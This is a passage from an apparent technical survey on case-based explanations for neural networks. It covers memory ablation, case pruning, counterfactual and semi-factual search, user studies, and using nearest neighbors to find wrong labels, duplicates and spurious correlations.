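The plainly trained network depended heavily on its memory, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 66 points with both parts of the memory off. Strong augmentation, which alters and blends training images, produced a more accurate network whose accuracy hardly depended on the memory. A blended image has no single label, so the usual training procedure stores nothing, and the researchers had to fill the memory with an extra pass through the unblended images after each round of training. Filling it made no clear difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 93.7% with the memory empty and 93.6% with it full.

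With strong augmentation, corrupting the memory with random vectors changed 28.8% of the CIFAR-10 predictions, while switching it off changed 4.0%. The random test alone might therefore exaggerate how much the retrieved items mattered, because most of the changes came from supplying the wrong vectors. Switching the memory off is closer to deleting the displayed cases.

The paper describes the retrieved items as "inspectable retrieval traces rather than complete class-level rationales" because the network pools information from all regions of the image before the final classifier, so a retrieved item affects the output only through that mixture. The labels of the retrieved items support this caution. On CIFAR-100, the most heavily weighted item in the last layer's local memory had the input's class only 1.9% of the time, and the one in the global memory 7.8% of the time, compared with 1% for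 random retrieval. A user looking at the top item would nearly always see another class, although the network was right about three times in four.

In *Memory as the Backbone*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed one class at a time from the memory of DuSAM, a network tested on labeling every pixel of a photograph. They scored the overlap between predicted and true regions out of 100. Removing a class's stored entries lowered its score from 42.90 to 42.27 on average. Writing five labeled regions back into the memory raised it to 42.76, with the weights still fixed. The scores of other classes hardly changed. The edits therefore mainly affected the intended class, but their effects were small because the weights also hold what the network learned about each class. By contrast, a k-NN classifier that loses every case of a class can no longer predict that class. DuSAM's entries are also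 running averages of many regions, so a developer can't delete one photograph from them.

### Deciding which cases to keep

Developers also delete cases to improve accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues classified every ImageNet training image using the rest of the training set as the memory, and counted how often each case was among the 100 neighbors behind a wrong decision. They then tried two remedies. Hard pruning deleted the 26,257 images, about 2% of the memory, that had contributed to at least 128 wrong decisions. Soft pruning kept every image but multiplied its vote weight by

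γ = 1.75 / (1 + v)

where v is the number of wrong decisions. One wrong decision lowers the weight to 0.88 of its normal value, ten to 0.16 and a hundred to 0.02. Images with none keep their full weight. With rank voting, accuracy on new images rose from 83.6% to 83.7% with hard pruning and to 84.1% with soft pruning. In one example, five neighbors had four different labels, and reducing the weights of the two nearest changed the prediction to the correct class.

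The count v doesn't reflect how often a case helped, so an image that took part in 1,000 correct decisions and ten wrong ones gets the same factor, 0.16, as one that took part only in ten wrong ones. Dividing v by the number of times the case voted might work better. Soft pruning also makes the explanation longer, because a case's weight depends on both its similarity to the input and its record with other images, and a user needs both numbers.

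Designers of classical case-based systems faced a similar choice because searching a large memory was slow, so they limited its size and needed a rule for what to delete. One existing rule kept the cases that saved the most work, calculated as how often a case was useful times the time it saved, minus the time spent checking it. In *Remembering To Forget*, Smyth and Keane (1995) pointed out that this rule can delete a rarely used case that is the only one able to solve certain problems. They sorted cases by their coverage, the set of problems that each can solve.

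| Type of case | Coverage | Effect of deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | Another case solves all the same problems and more | None |
| Support | Other cases in a group solve exactly the same problems | None, unless the whole group goes |
| Spanning | Overlaps areas that other cases cover | None, unless those cases go too |
| Pivotal | No other case can solve it | The system can no longer solve some problems |

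Their rule, footprint deletion, removes auxiliary cases first, then support, spanning and finally pivotal ones. They tested it on a system that valued houses. The system started with 50 cases, could store at most 75, and was given 160 new problems that it could learn from as it went. At the end, it could still solve all the problems with footprint deletion, compared with 86% with random deletion and 80% with the rule based on saved work. An analysis of the original 50 cases showed that 27 would have been enough, made up of 20 pivotal cases and one from each of seven support groups.

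The loss of a pivotal case is easier to notice in the house system, which fails to find a solution, than in a k-NN classifier, which always returns a label. If a k-NN classifier loses its only examples of a rare mushroom, it labels that mushroom as the nearest remaining species, and the larger distances may be the only sign of the error.

*Remembering to Add* addresses the same problem by choosing which cases to add to the memory. In *Remembering Why to Remember*, Leake and Wilson (2000) argue that a small memory with wide coverage does not always perform well, especially when some problems come up much more often than others. They argue that maintenance should be tied more directly to performance. Pruning by counting errors ties maintenance to performance, but only for inputs like those used in the count. An image that misleads the classifier about ordinary photographs could still be the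 most useful neighbor for a sketch.

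## Cases that contrast: nearest unlike neighbors, counterfactuals and semi-factuals

Deleting a stored case shows how an output depends on the memory. A person who receives a bad decision more often wants to know how it depends on the input, such as how much more they would have to earn to get a loan. The nearest supporting case shows that a similar person got the same result, but not how large a raise would change it.

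Suppose a lender uses a nearest-neighbor classifier with k = 1 that compares people only by income and has three cases in memory, and it refuses an applicant who earns 30,000.

| Income | Outcome | Distance | Use in an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Refused | 4 | Supporting case: "someone similar did not get the loan" |
| 38 | Refused | 8 | Semi-factual: "even at 38, you would not get the loan" |
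| 41 | Approved | 11 | Counterfactual: "if you earned 41, you would get the loan" |

A counterfactual here is a case or altered input that gets a different output from the original input, and a semi-factual is one that differs noticeably from it yet gets the same output. The nearest unlike neighbor is the closest stored case whose label differs from the input's predicted label. Dasarathy (1995), in *Nearest unlike neighbor (NUN)*, used it to measure confidence in a nearest-neighbor decision, so that a user could accept or reject the decision by comparing the measure with a threshold. People began using such cases as explanations only later.

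The decision changes somewhere between the cases at 38 and 41. With k = 1 it changes halfway, at 39.5, so the counterfactual of 41 is 1.5 higher than the applicant needs. The sparser the cases are, the larger this excess can be.

With k = 3, the counterfactual can be false. If there is another approval at 49, someone who earns 41 has neighbors at 41, 38 and 34, and the two refusals outvote the approval. The classifier would therefore refuse a new applicant with the same income as a past customer the lender approved. A developer can catch this by running each stored case through the classifier before showing it as a counterfactual.

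### Three searches for a semi-factual

KLEOR, Cummins and Bridge's alternative to hand-drawn utility curves, looks for a semi-factual between the input and its nearest unlike neighbor. Aryal and Keane (2023), in *"Even if" Explanations*, a survey of the field, write its three versions as follows:

- **Sim-Miss:** argmaxₓ Sim(x, nun)
- **Global-Sim:** argmaxₓ Sim(x, nun) + Sim(q, x) > Sim(q, nun)
- **Attr-Sim:** argmaxₓ Sim(x, nun) + max countₐ [Sim(qₐ, xₐ) > Sim(qₐ, nunₐ)]

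In these formulas, q is the input, nun is its nearest unlike neighbor, x ranges over the stored cases in q's class, and a ranges over the features. "Argmax" picks the x with the highest similarity, and each plus sign adds a condition to the search. Sim-Miss takes the case most similar to the nearest unlike neighbor. Global-Sim does the same but only considers cases that are closer to the input than the nearest unlike neighbor is. Attr-Sim applies that test to each feature separately, keeps the cases that pass it on the most features, and takes the one most similar to the nearest unlike neighbor.

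The three can select different cases. Suppose the lender also records years in the current job, and the applicant has an income of 30 and has been in the job for two years.

| Case | Income | Years in job | Distance from applicant | Distance from approved case | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 40 | 6 | 10.8 | – | – |
| Refusal 1 | 42 | 7 | 13.0 | 2.2 | Sim-Miss |
| Refusal 2 | 38 | 8 | 10.0 | 2.8 | Global-Sim |
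| Refusal 3 | 36 | 4 | 6.3 | 4.5 | Attr-Sim |

Refusal 1 lies beyond the approved case on both features, so it is a poor guide to where the applicant's decision would change. Global-Sim excludes it but accepts refusal 2, which has eight years in the job, more than the approved customer's six. Only refusal 3 lies between the applicant and the approved case on both features.

Cummins and Bridge also found that the nearest unlike neighbor can be on the wrong side of the boundary when k is greater than 1. If we add an approval at 32 to the one-feature example, the classifier with k = 3 still refuses the applicant at 30, because the refusals at 34 and 38 outvote the approval. But the nearest unlike neighbor is now the approval at 32, and no refusal lies between 30 and 32. Cummins and Bridge therefore skip any unlike case that is closer to the nearest same-class case than the input is. The case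 at 32 is only 2 away from the one at 34, while the applicant is 4 away, so the search moves on to 41.

They tested the three versions on breathalyzer data from 127 people in Dublin pubs. When no case met a version's conditions, the system showed the nearest same-class neighbor instead, which happened for 20% of inputs with Sim-Miss, 24% with Attr-Sim and 41% with Global-Sim. Thirty staff and students of their department compared pairs of explanations and picked the more convincing one. Sim-Miss beat the method with utility curves by 27 to 2, and tied with the more elaborate Attr-Sim at 14 each. The test used only correct predictions, and 16 of the 30 had already heard the idea behind the method.

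### Whether counterfactuals are the best guides

KLEOR relies on the idea that a counterfactual shows where to look for a semi-factual. Aryal and Keane (2024), in *Even-Ifs From If-Onlys*, tested this by comparing four methods that use a counterfactual as a guide with four that don't. They ran all eight on seven tables of data about such things as income, credit, diabetes and blood alcohol, and scored the results on five measures:

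- **Distance** from the input, where further is better.
- **Plausibility**, the distance to the nearest training case, where closer is better.
- **Confusability**, how easily the semi-factual could pass for a member of the other class, where lower is better.
- **Robustness**, how little the semi-factual changes when the input changes slightly.
- **Sparsity**, which is highest when only one feature differs.

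The table gives four of the measures for the Adult Income data, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Method | Counterfactual as guide | Semi-factual | Distance (high is good) | Plausibility (low is good) | Confusability (low is good) | Sparsity (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most Distant Neighbor | No | Stored | 0.255 | 0.046 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Local-Region | No | Stored | 0.364 | 0.069 | 0.888 | 0.19 |
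| DSER | No | Generated | 0.024 | 0.062 | 1 | 0.99 |
| S-GEN | No | Generated | 0.518 | 0.126 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| KLEOR (Attr-Sim) | Yes | Stored | 0.176 | 0.048 | 0.227 | 0.42 |
| PIECE | Yes | Generated | 0.124 | 0.108 | 0.796 | 0.783 |
| C2C-VAE | Yes | Generated | 0.488 | 0.078 | 0.975 | 0.1 |
| DiCE | Yes | Generated | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.844 | 0.7 |

Most Distant Neighbor ranked first on average across all the datasets and measures, followed by C2C-VAE and Local-Region. For each feature, Most Distant Neighbor searches only the input's own class for the case that differs most from the input on that feature while matching it on as many others as possible. It then keeps the best of these cases. Methods with and without a counterfactual guide alternated down the ranking, so Aryal and Keane concluded that using counterfactuals as guides does not lead to better semi-factuals.

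No method did well on every measure, partly because the measures conflict. DSER changes about one feature and stays very close to the query, so its sparsity is nearly perfect but its semi-factuals are unconvincing. C2C-VAE moves far from the query but changes almost every feature. KLEOR had the lowest robustness score on six of the seven datasets, probably because a small change in the input can change the nearest unlike neighbor and therefore the semi-factual. A method's average rank therefore depends on which measures the researchers chose, and none of the five is based on people's judgments.

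### Building a counterfactual from a known pair

A serious drawback of using stored cases as counterfactuals is that a useful one may not exist. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual good if it differs from the input in at most two features. In their example, an 80 kg man who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A good counterfactual is the same man drinking over an hour and a half, which puts him under. A bad one is a woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units over three hours after a full meal. She is also under the limit, but four features differ, so he can't tell which matters.

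In nearly all of 20 standard datasets, fewer than 1% of the pairs of cases from different classes differed in two features or fewer. Each case in such a pair is a good counterfactual for the other. A case needs only one, so the share of cases with a good counterfactual can be higher than the share of pairs that qualify. In a dataset on abalone, a type of shellfish, almost no pairs qualified, but just over 20% of the cases had a good counterfactual once nearly equal values counted as equal.

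Their method uses the few good pairs as patterns for new ones:

1. Find the stored pair whose first member is most similar to the input.
2. Copy the input, but take the one or two features on which the pair differs from the pair's second member.
3. Ask the model to classify the new case. If the class has changed, show it.
4. If not, try the values of those features from other cases of the second member's class, starting with the nearest, until the class changes.

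Suppose a man of 75 kg drank 5.5 units in an hour after a snack, and the model puts him over the limit. The closest pair is the 80 kg man and his good counterfactual, who differ only in time. The method builds a new case that keeps the 75 kg man's weight, units and snack but takes the counterfactual's time of an hour and a half. If the model still puts him over the limit, the method tries two hours, the time of the next nearest person under the limit.

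On five datasets, an average of about 11% of cases had a good counterfactual in the data. Steps 1 to 3 raised this to just over 40%, and step 4 to just under 94%. After step 4, the new counterfactuals were on average about 10% further from the input than those already in the data, but choosing the closer result whenever both stages succeeded made them closer on all five datasets. Keane and Smyth used distance as a stand-in for usefulness and did not test the counterfactuals on people.

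### Changing an image until the class changes

An image has no named features to swap, so Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, presented PIECE, a method that changes the embedding instead. For example, if a network classifies a handwritten 8 as a 3, PIECE can show the user what would have made the network classify it as an 8.

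PIECE first estimates how unusual the value of each activation in the network's last hidden layer would be among the training images that the network classifies as 8s. It counts a value as exceptional if its probability is below 5%. It then replaces the exceptional values with the ones expected for an 8, starting with the most unusual, but only where the change moves the network toward "8". Finally, it uses a GAN, a second network trained to produce realistic images, to search for an image whose embedding matches the altered one.

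Making all the replacements produces a counterfactual. Stopping just before the network's prediction changes produces a semi-factual. In one example, a 9 has such an open loop that it looks like a 4, but the network still classifies it as a 9.

Kenny and Keane compared PIECE with methods that make the smallest change that flips the prediction. PIECE's counterfactuals for 163 MNIST digits were 0.41 from the nearest training image in embedding space, against 0.99 to 1.03 for the other methods. They also used each method's counterfactuals as the entire memory of a k-NN classifier and tested it on ordinary digits. PIECE's images gave 69% of the accuracy that the real training set gives, and the others gave 35% to 44%. On the photographs in CIFAR-10, PIECE's advantage in distance was smaller, at 1.17 against 1.48 and 1.50. Its semi-factuals for 60 digits also moved further from the input than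 the other methods' did, but they became less plausible as they moved.

### Real cases and generated ones

Poché and colleagues argue for using real cases because a stored case is plausible by definition and because generating one requires a second opaque model to explain the first. They report that even recent image generators do not consistently produce plausible counterfactuals. In the 2024 benchmark, methods that retrieve stored cases also gave more plausible semi-factuals than most generators, but the plausibility measure favors stored cases because it rewards closeness to the training data.

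They also concede that datasets are usually too sparse to contain a close counterfactual for every input. For images, one must choose between a real case that may differ in many ways and a generated one that is close but depends on the generator. A real case may also be of little use as advice, because the man cannot become the woman who ate a full meal, even though she is a plausible person.

Several methods fall between retrieving a real case and generating a new one. Keane and Smyth's counterfactuals combine feature values from real cases in new ways, so the combination itself may not occur in any real case. Native Guide, which Keane and colleagues describe, retrieves the nearest unlike neighbor of a time series, such as a heartbeat recording, and uses it to alter only the stretch that most influences the network's prediction. An earlier version of PIECE had no image generator and instead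 retrieved the training image closest to the altered embedding. The result was always a real image, but it might not resemble the input.

### User tests

Counterfactuals ("if only") and semi-factuals ("even if") affect people differently. Aryal and Keane's survey describes a 2002 experiment by the psychologists Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne about Philip, who has an allergic reaction to an ice-cream sundae. Readers thought his choice had more to do with the reaction when they learned that another dessert would have spared him, and less when they learned that a banana split would also have made him ill. Semi-factuals can therefore make an outcome seem inevitable. An applicant who hears "even at 38" may give up, although 39.6 would have been enough.

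Semi-factuals may explain good outcomes better than counterfactuals do. In *The Utility of "Even if..." Semifactual Explanation to Optimise Positive Outcomes*, Kenny and Huang (2023) showed people three accepted loans and three refused ones, each with both kinds of explanation, and asked them to rate each explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5. For accepted loans, people rated semi-factuals significantly more useful, as one would expect, since a person with a loan gains more from learning that they could borrow extra than from learning how they might have been refused. However, Aryal and Keane (2024) list this study among the field's few user tests and consider all of them flawed in design.

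Aryal and Keane (2026), in *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI*, add to a semi-factual the reason the outcome stays the same. In their example, Mark has a credit score of 550 and gets a loan of $20,000. A plain semi-factual is that he could have borrowed $65,000 and still been accepted. Their version adds that his credit score makes this possible. The method moves step by step from the input to the semi-factual and tracks how much each feature contributes to the decision. The loan amount's contribution to acceptance falls, and the reason given is the other feature whose contribution rises most. They found this pattern in 89% of about 10,000 of the best semi-factuals from eight earlier methods. In their user studies, people preferred the longer explanation to the plain semi-factual.

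These tests measure what people like. Tests of understanding have been less favorable, at least for counterfactuals:

- *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) tested whether explanations helped people predict an image classifier's output. Counterfactuals gave no significant improvement over no explanation. A difference of the size observed would arise by chance about a quarter of the time (p = 0.258).
- *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) studied people judging loans with an AI's help. Those who saw counterfactuals understood the AI's information less well than those who saw no explanation (p = 0.039). They also understood their explanations less well than people whose explanations listed important features (p = 0.015). Six participants nevertheless called counterfactuals helpful and easy to read.
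- *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI* (2023) gave some participants a single counterfactual that covered several similar cases at once. Their confidence in their own predictions did not differ significantly from that of people who saw one counterfactual per case (p = 0.243).

In *Features of Explainability* (2022), people were slightly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with plain descriptions, and least satisfied with causal explanations. Most of these tests used tables of a few named features, so they provide little evidence about photographs.

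### What a contrasting case is faithful to

In the one-feature example with k = 1, only the case at 34 voted. Deleting it would not change the decision, because the case at 38 would then be nearest and is also a refusal. The cases at 38 and 41 had no vote, but they fix the point at which the decision changes. Without the case at 38, that point would fall from 39.5 to 37.5. Without the case at 41, it would rise to 43.5, because the next approval is at 49.

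The supporting case is therefore faithful to how the classifier computed this output, and the contrasting cases to how it would treat other inputs. An applicant who wants to reapply needs the contrasting cases.

The contrasting cases give a weaker guarantee when there is more than one feature. The boundary then has many pieces, each set by a different pair of cases, and the nearest unlike neighbor may not belong to the pair that sets the closest piece. For plain k-NN, a program can sometimes compute the closest point on the boundary exactly, as Barceló and colleagues did.

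When a twin-system explains a neural network, the decision boundary is the network's, and stored cases show only that two particular points lie on opposite sides of it. Even this holds only if the system uses the network's predictions for the stored cases instead of their labels. If the network wrongly predicts refusal for the approved customer at 41, that customer is not a counterfactual for the network. For this reason, PIECE models each class from the images that the network assigns to it, including those it misclassifies.

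The wording of an explanation can also imply more than the case supports. "Even at 38, you would not get the loan" describes this applicant with only the income changed. A real customer who earned 38 probably also had different debts and a different job, so that customer's refusal doesn't show that this applicant would be refused at 38. A developer can check by changing only the income in the applicant's record to 38 and running the classifier again.

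The phrase also suggests that the answer is no at every income from 30 to 38. Poché and colleagues, drawing on Cummins and Bridge, warn that a line between a semi-factual and a counterfactual may cross the decision boundary several times. The same can happen between the input and the semi-factual. A few extra predictions at points along the line would find most such crossings.

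## Using neighbors to find mislabeled data, duplicates and spurious correlations

A nearest unlike neighbor shows roughly where a decision changes. If it is almost identical to the input, though, one of the two labels may simply be wrong. Developers use neighbors to look for three kinds of problem:

- **Wrong labels.** A label is suspect if it disagrees with the labels of the nearest cases.
- **Duplicates.** Two items are probably copies of each other if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold.
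- **Spurious correlations.** A network may have learned a false shortcut if the neighbors of an input it gets wrong share a feature that should not affect the label.

Wrong labels and duplicates are faults in the data, so a retrieved case can reveal them even if it played no part in any prediction. For example, a person can see that two photographs are the same. Detecting a spurious correlation requires knowing what the network learned, so it matters whether the neighbors reflect how the network works.

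### Letting neighbors vote on a label

In 1972 Wilson proposed discarding every training case whose label disagreed with its three nearest neighbors. Bahri, Jiang and Gupta (2020), in *Deep k-NN for Noisy Labels*, applied the idea to neural networks:

1. Train a preliminary network on the data, including the wrong labels.
2. Run every training case through it and store the logits, the class scores that the network computes just before the softmax.
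3. For each case, find the k cases with the closest logits and take their most common label.
4. Remove the case if its own label is different, or send it to a person for review.
5. Train a new network on the cases that remain.

For example, the filter removes a photograph labeled "cat" if 430 of its 500 neighbors are labeled "dog" and 40 are labeled "cat". If the developer has a small set of trusted labels, the method also trains a preliminary network on those alone, then uses whichever network does better on trusted examples that neither was trained on.

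Bahri and colleagues replaced labels at random, at 11 rates from 0 to 100%, and plotted the final network's test error against the rate. The table gives the area under that curve (lower is better) when 5% of the training data had trusted labels. Gold Loss Correction, a competing method, uses the trusted labels to estimate how often each class is mislabeled as another.

| Dataset | No filtering | Gold Loss Correction | Neighbor filter |
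|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 2.75 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 4.95 | 1.99 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6.74 | 5.43 | 5.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.29 | 9.59 | 9.57 |

The filter helped a lot on digits but did slightly worse than no filtering on CIFAR-100. Bahri and colleagues suspect that 100 logits, one per class, are too many dimensions for a good neighbor search.

The filter was also weaker on CIFAR-10 and SVHN when the errors followed a pattern. Suppose half of all cat photographs have the wrong label, and the neighbors of each cat are other cats. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over nine other classes, about 50% of a cat's neighbors are labeled "cat" and about 6% are labeled with each other class, so the vote is right. If every wrong label is "dog", the vote is equally likely to return either label. Real annotators tend to make patterned errors because they confuse classes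 that look alike. The guarantee that Bahri and colleagues prove similarly requires more correctly labeled cases when the mislabeled ones are closer together.

A neighbor vote can also flag correct labels near the boundary between two classes. Nguyen et al. (2026) therefore use the vote only as a first check in *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels*. Their system, Relabeler, trains a model on the cases that pass and accepts a flagged label if the model predicts the same one.

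*An Adaptive Data-Cleaning Framework for Noisy-Label Detection* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the neighbor vote with other signals. The method uses the share of neighbors with a different label, and sets the number of neighbors to the square root of the class size, which is about 71 for a class of 5,000. It adds the distance to the nearest cluster center and, in one version, a measure of how badly the network fitted the label during training. A statistical model then divides the cases into two groups, so nobody has to choose a threshold. On 100 ImageNet classes with 40% wrong labels, the method found at least 98% of the wrong labels. That figure doesn't count the correct labels it flagged by mistake, and the researchers tested only random errors, which are the easiest for a vote to catch.

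### When the encoder has memorized the errors

A network that trains for long enough learns to predict the wrong labels in its training data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers for 40 passes through CIFAR data with human labels, 40.2% of which were wrong. By the end, the networks predicted 99 to 100% of the wrong labels. They then flagged every image whose last-layer embedding was closer to the average of another class than to that of its labeled class. This caught at most 7% of the errors. Training had moved the embedding of a cat labeled "dog" close to those of dogs, so the comparison no longer flagged it.

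The same comparison had worked well after two passes, before the networks had fitted many of the errors. A developer who saved an early copy of the network can search that instead. They can also search an earlier layer, where Baldock and colleagues found that relabeled images were still near their original classes. Li and colleagues use the gradient, which shows which of the network's weights an image would change and in what proportions. On the same data, their method caught 31 to 72% of the errors, and 94 to 98% of the labels it flagged were wrong. In all 22 settings they tested, it also ranked wrong labels better than a vote of the ten nearest neighbors in the finished network's embeddings.

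Training the encoder without labels avoids the problem altogether. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, present a method called SelfClean, which trains such an encoder on the dataset itself. It then finds two distances for each case, to the nearest case with the same label (d₌) and to the nearest with a different one (d≠), and computes

score = d≠² / (d₌² + d≠²)

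A case at distance 0.1 from its own class and 0.3 from another scores 0.9. If the distances are reversed, it scores 0.1. A person reviews the cases from lowest score to highest.

The table shows how well this ranking works. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one, so 50% is chance. The last two rows come from *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real errors.

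| Data | Wrong labels | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays of body parts | 5%, planted at random | 99.2% |
| Everyday objects (STL-10) | 5%, planted at random | 90.7% |
| Skin conditions (DDI) | 5%, planted at random | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10N | 9%, from comparing two sets of human labels | 61.1% |
| Skin diseases (Fitzpatrick17k) | 32%, judged "clearly wrong" by medical crowd workers | 58.3% |

SelfClean did best of the methods tested on both sets of real errors, but on skin diseases it was barely better than chance. There, at most 35 of the 100 labels each method ranked most suspicious were wrong, compared with about 32 in a random sample of 100. The benchmark's answers are also uncertain, since three dermatologists who checked a sample agreed only weakly about which labels were wrong, and the crowd matched their majority opinion 67% of the time.

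SelfClean also has an automatic mode, which decides how many cases to flag. In 2023 it estimated that fewer than 1% of the Fitzpatrick17k labels were wrong, but people later found that 32% were. A short list of flagged cases is therefore poor evidence that a dataset is clean. A flagged case can also be labeled correctly, since a dataset's only photograph of a rare disease must have neighbors with other labels, so the 2023 paper advises against deleting cases just because they were flagged.

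The approach extends beyond images with class labels. *Representation-Based Data Quality Audits for Audio* (2025) adapts SelfClean to sound recordings. *LEMoN* (2024) checks an image's caption by finding the most similar images and comparing their captions with the original caption. It also finds the most similar captions and compares their images with the original image.

### Apparent mistakes that are wrong labels

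When a classifier's prediction conflicts with a label, either could be wrong. Papernot and McDaniel searched for test images where DkNN's prediction had high credibility but differed from the dataset's label. In MNIST they found a 4 labeled as a 9, and in SVHN a 5 labeled as a 1. Other images were ambiguous, such as a digit that the writer had probably corrected from a 5 to a 0. Two house-number images were labeled with a digit cut off at the left edge instead of the one in the center. They found no wrong labels among the traffic signs in GTSRB. They give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how often such a conflict means the label is wrong.

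Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, tested how well neighbors reveal mislabeled training data. They took 1,666 pairs of sentences, each labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and deliberately mislabeled 10% of them. They trained the text classifier BERT on these pairs and gave it new ones. Whenever its prediction differed from the label of the nearest training case, they marked that case as a suspect. On average, 84% of the suspects were mislabeled, and the search found 73% of the planted errors (about 122 of 167), with about 23 false alarms. Finding as many by checking the training cases with the highest loss first would have required going through about 65% of the data.

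Wrong test labels can make a classifier look worse than it is. Geirhos and colleagues examined four random mistakes that their k-NN classifier made on ImageNet-A. In one, it predicted a type of fence and the official label was "teddy bear". The neighbors all looked reasonable, so the researchers questioned the dataset's labels. Four images are too few to confirm that the labels are wrong, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) notes that nobody has independently relabeled ImageNet-A. It estimates that 36 to 44% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a similar benchmark of difficult images. Choosing images that models get wrong also selects for wrong labels, because a model that is right about a mislabeled image appears to fail. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) found that errors in ImageNet's own validation labels carry over into test sets derived from it.

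### Finding duplicates

Websites often reuse the same picture in different sizes or colors, so a program that collects images from the web gathers many near-copies. If one copy is in the training set and another is in the test set, a network can classify the test image correctly by memorizing the training copy.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched for such pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained a small network on the training images and used its embeddings to find the nearest training image to each test image. One person then looked through the pairs in order of increasing distance and stopped after 20 in a row were different, because a distance threshold that caught most duplicates would also have caught many pairs that were merely similar. They counted as duplicates exact copies, altered versions of the same shot, and different pictures that a viewer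 could tell apart only at second glance.

In CIFAR-100, 891 test images had a duplicate in the training set and another 104 duplicated other test images, together about 10% of the test set. In CIFAR-10 the figures were 286 and 39, or 3.25%. Barz and Denzler replaced these images with new ones from the same source and retested several networks.

| Network | CIFAR-10 error, original | CIFAR-10 error, duplicates replaced | CIFAR-100 error, original | CIFAR-100 error, duplicates replaced |
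|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 5.26% | 5.77% | 26.05% | 29.24% |
| WRN-28-10 | 3.89% | 4.25% | 18.95% | 21.48% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.90% | 4.20% | 18.62% | 21.02% |
| PyramidNet-272 | 3.58% | 4.00% | 17.05% | 19.38% |

The networks had higher error rates than their published scores, but their ranking hardly changed. ResNet-110 misclassified only 2.9% of the CIFAR-100 test images that had a duplicate in the training set. Dropping those images without replacing them would have raised its error to about 28.3%, so the duplicates explain roughly two of the three percentage points by which its error rose when they were replaced. The remaining increase suggests that the replacement images were somewhat harder than the originals.

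*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), however, reports that removing near-duplicates from its test sets barely changed the results of a network trained on the 300-million-image JFT dataset.

Neighbor search is much better at finding duplicates than wrong labels. On Fitzpatrick17k, SelfClean's AUROC for duplicates was 92%, and the 1,000 pairs it ranked highest were all real duplicates. Two methods that compare pixels did no better than chance. Duplicates were harder to find among X-rays, which all look much alike. When Gröger and colleagues planted altered copies among X-rays, the AUROC was 98.5%, but so many non-duplicate pairs had similar distances that a reviewer would have had to reject hundreds for each real duplicate.

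Duplicates matter more for a k-NN classifier, which can find the copy and use its label. When the same researchers removed the problem images they had found from Fitzpatrick17k's test data, a k-NN classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy across classes, fell by 4.1 points, while a linear classifier's fell by 0.6. Duplicates inside the memory also distort the explanation. If three of five neighbors are copies of one photograph, the user sees three votes based on one piece of evidence. A developer who deletes a photograph at its owner's request must also delete the copies, or the classifier will retrieve one of them instead.

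### Neighbors that share an irrelevant feature

To look for a spurious correlation, Rajani and colleagues start with an input the network gets wrong, retrieve its nearest training cases, and look for a feature those cases share. They then check the suspected correlation with another method.

In one example, BERT wrongly classified a pair of sentences as a contradiction. The first sentence describes a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt jumping into the air, and the second states that his feet are off the ground. The four nearest training pairs all mentioned colors, such as purple shorts or black boots, and all had the label "contradiction", which suggested that BERT associated color words with contradictions. LIME, which changes an input slightly to see which words affect the prediction, confirmed that color words had a strong effect.

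Rajani and colleagues then trained BERT on a larger set, which added versions of the original pairs that people had edited just enough to change the label. BERT classified the example correctly, but it had learned a new shortcut. It labeled another pair, which was neutral, a contradiction, and all four of that pair's neighbors contained the word "not". "Not" was more common in the edited data, and BERT's accuracy fell by 10% on pairs that contained a negation but whose second sentence followed from the first. Wallace and colleagues had found no text neighbors that a person could interpret, so the interpretable neighbors here may be partly due to BERT's better embeddings.

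The researchers also tested whether the retrieved cases had mattered in training by removing the 10% of training cases that the search returned most often and retraining BERT. Its accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% after removing a random 10%. Most twin-system studies lack this kind of retraining test. The result shows that frequently retrieved cases are important to the network's overall accuracy, but not that the four pairs about colors caused the mistake about the jumping man.

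Papernot and McDaniel examined a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football, which a ResNet trained on ImageNet had labeled "basketball". Earlier researchers had presented this as a possible case of racial bias. The ten nearest training images showed seven black and three white basketball players. The basketballs were in the air, like the football, and had a similar color. When Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the ball, the label changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white, on green lawns. They conclude that the ball probably contributed to the first label, perhaps along with skin color.

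The cropping is better evidence than the neighbors because it changed the input and the prediction changed with it, although the crop also removed whatever else was in that part of the picture. The neighbors came only from the predicted class, at the last hidden layer, so they could not have been evidence against the prediction. Finding black players in seven of the ten neighbors also means little without knowing what share of ImageNet's basketball pictures show black players. If that share is about 70%, the search revealed nothing about skin color. A developer could compare the two shares and repeat the search over all classes and at earlier layers.

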